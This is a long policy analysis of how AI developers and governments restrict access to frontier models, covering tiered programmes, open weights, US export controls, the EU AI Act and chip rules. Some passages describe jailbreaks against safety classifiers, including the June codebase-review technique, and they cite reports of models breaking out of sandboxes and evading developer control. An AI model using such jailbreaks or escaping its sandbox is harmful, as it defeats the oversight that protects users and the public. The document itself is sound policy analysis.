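| Secrecy order | Only if the company seeks a patent | Only if the university seeks a patent | Only if the student seeks a patent |
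| Export controls | Apply while the method is secret | Excluded as fundamental research | Excluded if the student intends to publish |
| Court injunction | Must overcome the presumption against prior restraint | Same | Same |

The company is the easiest to reach. Commerce could send it an is-informed letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. This could stop it from sharing the method with foreign customers or foreign staff. But the export rules would no longer cover the method if the company published it, so export controls are most useful against an owner who already wants to keep the method secret.

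The university team could post its paper the day it finished writing. The agency that funded the work could ask for a delay, but only if it knew about the paper, and the team could refuse. If the team had accepted a sponsor's right to block publication, the fundamental-research exclusion might no longer apply, and the university might need licences for the team's foreign members.

The student's nationality makes little difference to publication, because the First Amendment protects foreigners living in the United States and the export rules don't cover published papers, whoever wrote them. Nationality would matter if the student joined the company as an intern, because the company might then need a licence to explain its secret methods to the student. It would also matter if the student kept the discovery private and took it to an employer in their home country, since that could be an export.

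If the student made the discovery after returning home, without using controlled American technology, almost none of these tools would apply. If the student applied for a US patent, a secrecy order could keep the invention out of American patent records, but it could not stop a university in the student's own country from publishing the paper.

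## How companies restrict access to their models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it and change that choice later, whereas researchers can't control who reads a paper once it is public. The company has to decide whether to release the model, who gets it first, which requests the model should refuse, and whether to publish the weights.

A company's decisions about access and safeguards depend on each other. If it has safeguards it trusts, it can release a model to more people. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model partly because it had no such safeguards, and two months later it offered a model of the same class to everyone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer limit who uses that model or prevent users from removing its safeguards.

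### From GPT-2 to hosted models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which gave it control only over the timing. It could watch for misuse between stages, but it couldn't take back a version it had already published.

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. Shevlane writes that users needed OpenAI's approval, and developers needed a second approval to build applications on the model. He acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for this.

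Shevlane's 2022 case for structured access starts from two weaknesses of publishing. A developer can't revoke information it has shared, and recipients can pass it on. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. He compares this to laboratories that screen orders for DNA before making it.

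Most commercial developers came to work this way. By 2024, according to Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, hosted access was becoming the standard, and the French company Mistral, which had started by publishing its models, had kept its latest one closed. In 2026 the leading American developers went further and began to limit access according to who the customer was, mainly because their models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

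### Anthropic's invited partners

Anthropic initially limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. On 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. It had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public.

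In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Project Glasswing. The common criterion was how much damage an attack on an organisation's code could do, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

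Inviting the most important organisations first quickly gets a scarce tool to the people who maintain widely used software. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and the project had about 200 members in June.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic then sold one model under two names. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5, the version for the general public, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like a distillation attempt, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, and only Glasswing members could use it at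 first. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists.

Fable's users therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which is enough for many purposes but not for specialists. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it preferred an overly broad filter to a delayed release. It has since narrowed the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

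The arrangement depends on these filters. If someone found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, Fable's users could do what Anthropic allows only Mythos's users to do. Testers in an outside bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test before the June release. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

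### Who can apply

Since October, organisations have been able to seek access without an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access, all of which include the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations only | Organisations only |
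| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity, description of the work, basic security controls | Proof of experience, such as an accreditation or certified testers, and background checks | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
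| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Everyone else can still use the generally available models to review code and fix known flaws. Some customers can also use Mythos indirectly, without being able to give it arbitrary instructions. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code, even if they haven't joined the programme. Approved security firms can apply to use the models on a client's behalf, as long as the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. These arrangements help defenders who would not qualify for direct access, and give them less to misuse.

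Anthropic can also refuse access for reasons that an applicant can't easily change. In October it said these included the laws of the country where an organisation works, the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to share access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that biologists have a separate verification programme.

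### OpenAI and Google

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that people could apply to join from the start. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a limited set of organisations could get models with fewer restrictions. In April OpenAI added more levels, the highest of which gave access to a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview in the same month.

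OpenAI described three levels of access for its next model, GPT-5.5. The ordinary version could review and patch code. Verified defenders could also use GPT-5.5 to analyse malware and confirm flaws. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks and required stronger checks. These levels closely resemble those Anthropic adopted in October.

OpenAI now offers such access under the name Daybreak. It says it considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor depends on how useful the applicant is to others, so a small firm could lose out to a large one that is no more trustworthy.

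When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted initial access to it, Business Today reported.

### Deciding whether to publish the weights

A company can correct a mistake in any of these programmes by changing a filter or closing an account, but it can't recall weights once it has published them. It therefore needs better evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

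Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers publish weights only where there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. As an example of how inconsistent current practice is, they note that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that general benchmarks don't measure that danger, but nobody was applying a common test to both models.

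Özcan and colleagues propose a system in which developers could still publish most models openly. For models that exceed a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, they suggest two kinds of limited access. A developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Or it could offer a sandbox, in which researchers experiment on the model without downloading the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open release, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

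The sandbox is much safer than an approved download, because a single leak of the downloaded file would make the model public. If each approved organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 87% with 200, the size of Project Glasswing in June. A licence would not help much. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it.

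They also want developers to build safeguards into the weights, for example by making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. They describe these methods as promising but immature, and warn that retraining a model can weaken its safeguards even when users don't intend it. A test of whether weights are safe to publish should therefore include attempts to retrain the model for harmful uses.

### The July 2026 dispute

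The debate over open weights intensified greatly in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research. In response, a large group of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

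The signatories argue that open models increase competition and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of published weights, but say that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

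Anthropic then published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing to stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed, above a certain level of capability.

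Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, he worries that attackers would gain more in biology, and he wants tests to settle such questions. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

If open and closed models had to pass the same test, open developers would reach the limit of what they may release well before closed ones. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe for the public only because classifiers stood between the model and its users. If a developer published a model with the same abilities, users could run it without the classifiers, and it would presumably fail the test. Restricting open developers more may be right if the danger is real, but where the threshold is set would also affect how much competition closed developers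 face.

### Whom the thresholds favour

Critics of closure have long suspected that safety arguments protect the companies making them. Chatham House noted in 2024 that calls for governments to license AI development often came from large AI companies, and warned that licences could concentrate development in those companies.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya applies this criticism to Amodei's proposals in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm considers his security concerns credible, but points out that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It approves of exempting less capable models and says that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

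The exemption protects small developers only while their models are weak. Suppose the required tests cost $2 million. They would add less than 1% to the cost of a $300 million training run, but 20% to the cost of a $10 million run that reached the same capability. A government could remove most of this disadvantage by paying for the tests.

Commercial interest is a poor guide to who is right. Anthropic would face less competition if open models were scarcer, but so would Google and OpenAI, which signed the letter. Other signatories have reasons to want more open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips needed to run them. Anthropic's proposal would also bind Anthropic, which counts in its favour, though a company can accept a rule that burdens its rivals more.

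It matters more who sets the threshold and whether outsiders can check it. Özcan and colleagues would give the main role to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. An institute has no model to sell, but it might still depend on companies for access and expertise. It should therefore publish its thresholds and test methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

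### Signs that tiering is failing

An access programme can exclude people it should admit for reasons unrelated to security, so an official reviewing one should first look at its criteria. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said new members had to meet its security requirements, but the announcement didn't list them. The October programme is much clearer, since applicants for Red Team Access can see which certificates and accreditations count. Decisions about Specialized Access are harder to predict because the US government takes part in them. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

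Applicants also need a way to challenge a mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but its instructions include no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so a security firm that relies on the model could lose it while handling a client's emergency.

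Finally, access may follow commercial ties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. These ties don't prove favouritism, because the three companies run so much of the world's software that an impartial selector would probably have picked them too.

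Money need not exclude every small firm. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of free usage for defenders, including open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But a testing firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been in business for at least a year to get Red Team Access. Firms can advertise their approval. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported one security company's acceptance as news, so a firm that Anthropic refuses may also lose customers. A regulator could check for favouritism by comparing Anthropic's approval rates and times for its existing customers with those for unconnected firms that submit similar evidence.

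## How a government can restrict access to a model

A government that disagrees with a company about who should use a model can ask the company to cooperate, apply an existing law written for another purpose, or pass a new law. The US government tried the first two within ten days of each other in June 2026. The European Union had already passed a new law, and members of Congress were drafting several.

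### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

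The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers, which works as follows.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

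Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The abandoned draft had a 90-day window, and an earlier draft would have made the review compulsory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

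The length of a review matters because it delays defenders' access to the model too. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber capabilities. If open-weight developers progress at the same speed whether or not a closed model is on sale, a 30-day review uses up about 14% to 25% of defenders' head start, and a 90-day review uses up about 43% to 75%.

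The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the arrangement will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that hackers may target the agencies that collect sensitive details about the models.

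### How voluntary the review is

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the unpublished framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the test metrics or said when companies would start using them.

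The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the licensing clause doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026). A company can still refuse a review, but it has to consider how BIS might respond.

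### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department has regularly used is-informed letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters are private and often come before a public rule. The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June was much broader. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

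Anthropic received the US government's directive at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that an Anthropic customer later claimed in court that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models covered by the directive for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

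On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This made some sense, because the government knew who the partners were, whereas anyone could use Fable 5 and the dispute was about whether its safeguards worked.

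Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. DW reports that this followed Anthropic's agreement to, among other things, proactively look for and deal with security problems. Personal relations may also have played a part. According to The Next Web (2026), people close to the talks told Bloomberg that there was less friction because Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background. A company that gets on badly with officials has reason to worry about a process that depends on private talks, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

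### What the jailbreak did

The government was worried that a jailbreak could give Fable 5's users abilities that Anthropic reserved for users of Mythos 5.

Lutnick's letter said officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said an American company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak, concerned that users could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

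The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House. When asked about this in July, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter, which he attributed to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, the federal testing body.

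Anthropic's account was much less alarming. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders used this ability every day.

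Both accounts could be partly true. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same answer. Whether this justified the letter depends on how much more Fable 5 could find than models that remained on sale. Anthropic has made that comparison, but it is also the company with the most to lose. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the government's comparison in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that Representative Liccardo's office published. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard.

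The restriction was also poorly matched to the problem. Any jailbreak that worked for foreigners would also work for American criminals, but the letter didn't forbid Anthropic from serving them. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners.

### The legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, the letter relied on two provisions.

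Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, which they said section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires.

Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It applies to anything "subject to the EAR".

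Kessler told the July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licence applications. That is a reasonable defence of using the second provision, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could use the first without the steps the House members cited.

Mayer Brown calls Commerce's approach novel and raises three difficulties.

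**Whether a model is "technology"**

The Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Lutnick's letter didn't identify that item. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, would have controlled model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

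The Commerce Department could reply that a model that can write attack software contains the information needed to develop such software. This would be a more convincing reason to control particular capabilities than to control everything the model does.

**Whether remote use is an export.** Anthropic's customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

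This objection seems the strongest, because it would apply even if the model were clearly controlled technology. Commerce might answer that the opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, whereas a model's replies can contain dangerous technical information. But that would justify requiring a licence only for those replies, and most of what a Canadian lawyer asks Fable 5, for example, would be harmless.

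Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access. The firm takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. The bill is weak evidence of this, because legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt. The same uncertainty affects controls on rented chips.

The rules on military intelligence users concern specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's licence requirement covered every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this concern to impose a worldwide requirement has no precedent.

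Commerce has a better argument here than it would for a shipment of chips, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in a third country and the online service may not notice. But this doesn't explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could easily identify.

Even if Commerce won on all these points, a similar letter would probably do little to restrict access to a model whose weights were already public, because the EAR don't cover most published technology.

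### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Its product depended on Fable 5, and it had employees in Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

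Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case therefore produced no ruling on any of these objections. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

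She was speaking for her client's side, but she is right that the legal position is no clearer than before. Commerce can send another such letter, and the recipient will have to decide within hours whether to disobey and risk penalties. Anthropic complied even though it thought the order was a mistake.

A short restriction is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge decides the case, but it can still do lasting harm. Five senators warned on 3 August that customers would avoid building American models into important work if they could lose access without notice. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, asked the administration what notice, evidence and appeal a company would get. It also asked how officials record the model changes they request informally while threatening export controls. If officials keep no record, outsiders cannot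 review these requests.

### The EU's powers to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has public criteria for classifying AI (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Cooley, 2026).

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria listed in an annex.

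Under Article 91, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

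The Commission's power to fine these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge the system by. On paper it is more predictable than an is-informed letter, but it would probably be slower, because the Commission may have to request information, evaluate the model and hold talks with the developer before restricting it. The Commission also doesn't approve models before release, so European users may already have a dangerous model when an investigation starts. Any restriction would apply only in the EU.

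The compute threshold is easy to publish and check, but it measures how much computation went into training rather than what the model can do. A specialised model could be dangerous well below the threshold. The NSA's test measures a dangerous capability directly, which is a better basis for a restriction, but developers can't tell in advance whether their model would be restricted without asking the agency.

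### Proposals for compulsory testing

Several people have asked Congress to give American practice a similar legal basis. They disagree about who should set the standards and how easily the government should be able to stop a release.

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also impose a "duty of care" on developers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A "reasonable steps" standard can cover new dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee, but a developer may not know whether it has done enough until an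 official objects.

On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. It also wanted compulsory, independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

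Anthropic's draft bill is the most specific about when the government could stop a model. According to a Politico report of 16 October, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

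Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce, and no other agency, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

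Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to convince a judge that the June jailbreak created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack. He would have failed if Anthropic's account is accurate, but might have succeeded if foreign intelligence services could have used the jailbreak to find serious unknown flaws. Even then, proving that an attack was imminent would have been difficult. Anthropic is therefore proposing a standard that would have protected it in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

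Congress had passed none of these proposals by mid-October, when it was out of session until after the midterm elections.

### Comparing the routes

| | Executive order | Is-informed letter | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No, the threshold is classified | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Hours | Probably weeks or months | 72 hours to report a risk, then a court hearing |
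| Appeal | The order creates no right to sue | Possible in court, but the main questions remain open | EU courts | A judge decides before any suspension |
| Precision | Covers individual models, but only their cyber capabilities | Aimed at foreigners, but cut off everyone | Can require a fix instead of a withdrawal | Covers three named dangers, but suspends the whole model |

The is-informed letter is the fastest tool, and speed matters when a company has already released a model. But a law could keep most of that speed and still provide an appeal. For example, Congress could let Commerce suspend a capability immediately for 14 days if it gave the developer its evidence on the first day. The suspension would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The government could show sensitive evidence to the judge privately and publish a summary once the developer had fixed the problem. In June,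 such a law would have forced a decision before Anthropic and Lutnick had finished negotiating.

The government can also publish its criteria without revealing how to carry out an attack. It could announce, for example, that it will restrict models that can complete a simulated intrusion of a certain length unaided, but keep the test itself secret. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach under existing law, in which Commerce could work out which technical features concern it and then publish them in an export-control category meant for newly controlled items.

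How precisely a government can restrict access depends partly on what companies can do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. This may be practical for Mythos, whose users mostly go through a verification programme. It would be a large undertaking for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A foreign intelligence service could also get around the checks by using an American's account.

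Restricting what a model does would usually be easier than restricting who uses it. Anthropic already sent Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model. The government could have ordered Anthropic to do the same with all requests to find or fix software flaws until both had examined the jailbreak. Programmers would have had a worse assistant for a few weeks, and some attackers might have found a way round the wider filter, but Legion could have kept using Fable 5 for legal work.

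## Restricting access to compute

A government can also restrict access to the chips that developers need to train and run models. Chips are easier to control than ideas, because only a few firms make the most advanced ones, and officials can count chips and block shipments.

Restricting access to chips does not remove models that already exist. A company with enough chips to run Kimi K3, for example, can keep running it even if later shipments are blocked.

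A restriction on compute also weakens as developers learn to train models with less of it. Suppose a company has an eighth of the compute it needs to train a certain model, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years the company can train that model with the chips it already has. But the leading developers can use the same methods on far more chips, so by then they will probably have a more capable model. Restricting compute therefore works better for keeping a rival behind than for keeping a particular dangerous capability scarce.

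### From chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original test depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so a manufacturer could pass it by slowing the links without reducing the chips' computing power. BIS replaced this with a test of performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

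Companies with a parent in China needed a licence to obtain these chips anywhere in the world, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. It was less clear whether these companies could rent the chips, and many did. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) attributes this largely to data centres serving Chinese customers.

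In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule favoured 18 close partners and set the strictest terms for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. It gave every other country a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which the country could double by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

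BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open weights. The control would therefore have applied to files that their owners already wanted to keep secret, and would mainly have affected where developers could store them.

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also warned suppliers that a data centre training models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It did not say that all such training was illegal, and the rentals continued.

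### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted the rentals with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

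The central provision requires a licence to supply chips to some data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies from restricted countries. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS adds up the processing performance that all such customers receive, and counts separate sites as one data centre if they share work and resources through a network.

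A second article in the National Law Review (2026) and law firms' summaries describe what suppliers and data centres have to do.

1. The supplier obtains the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them.
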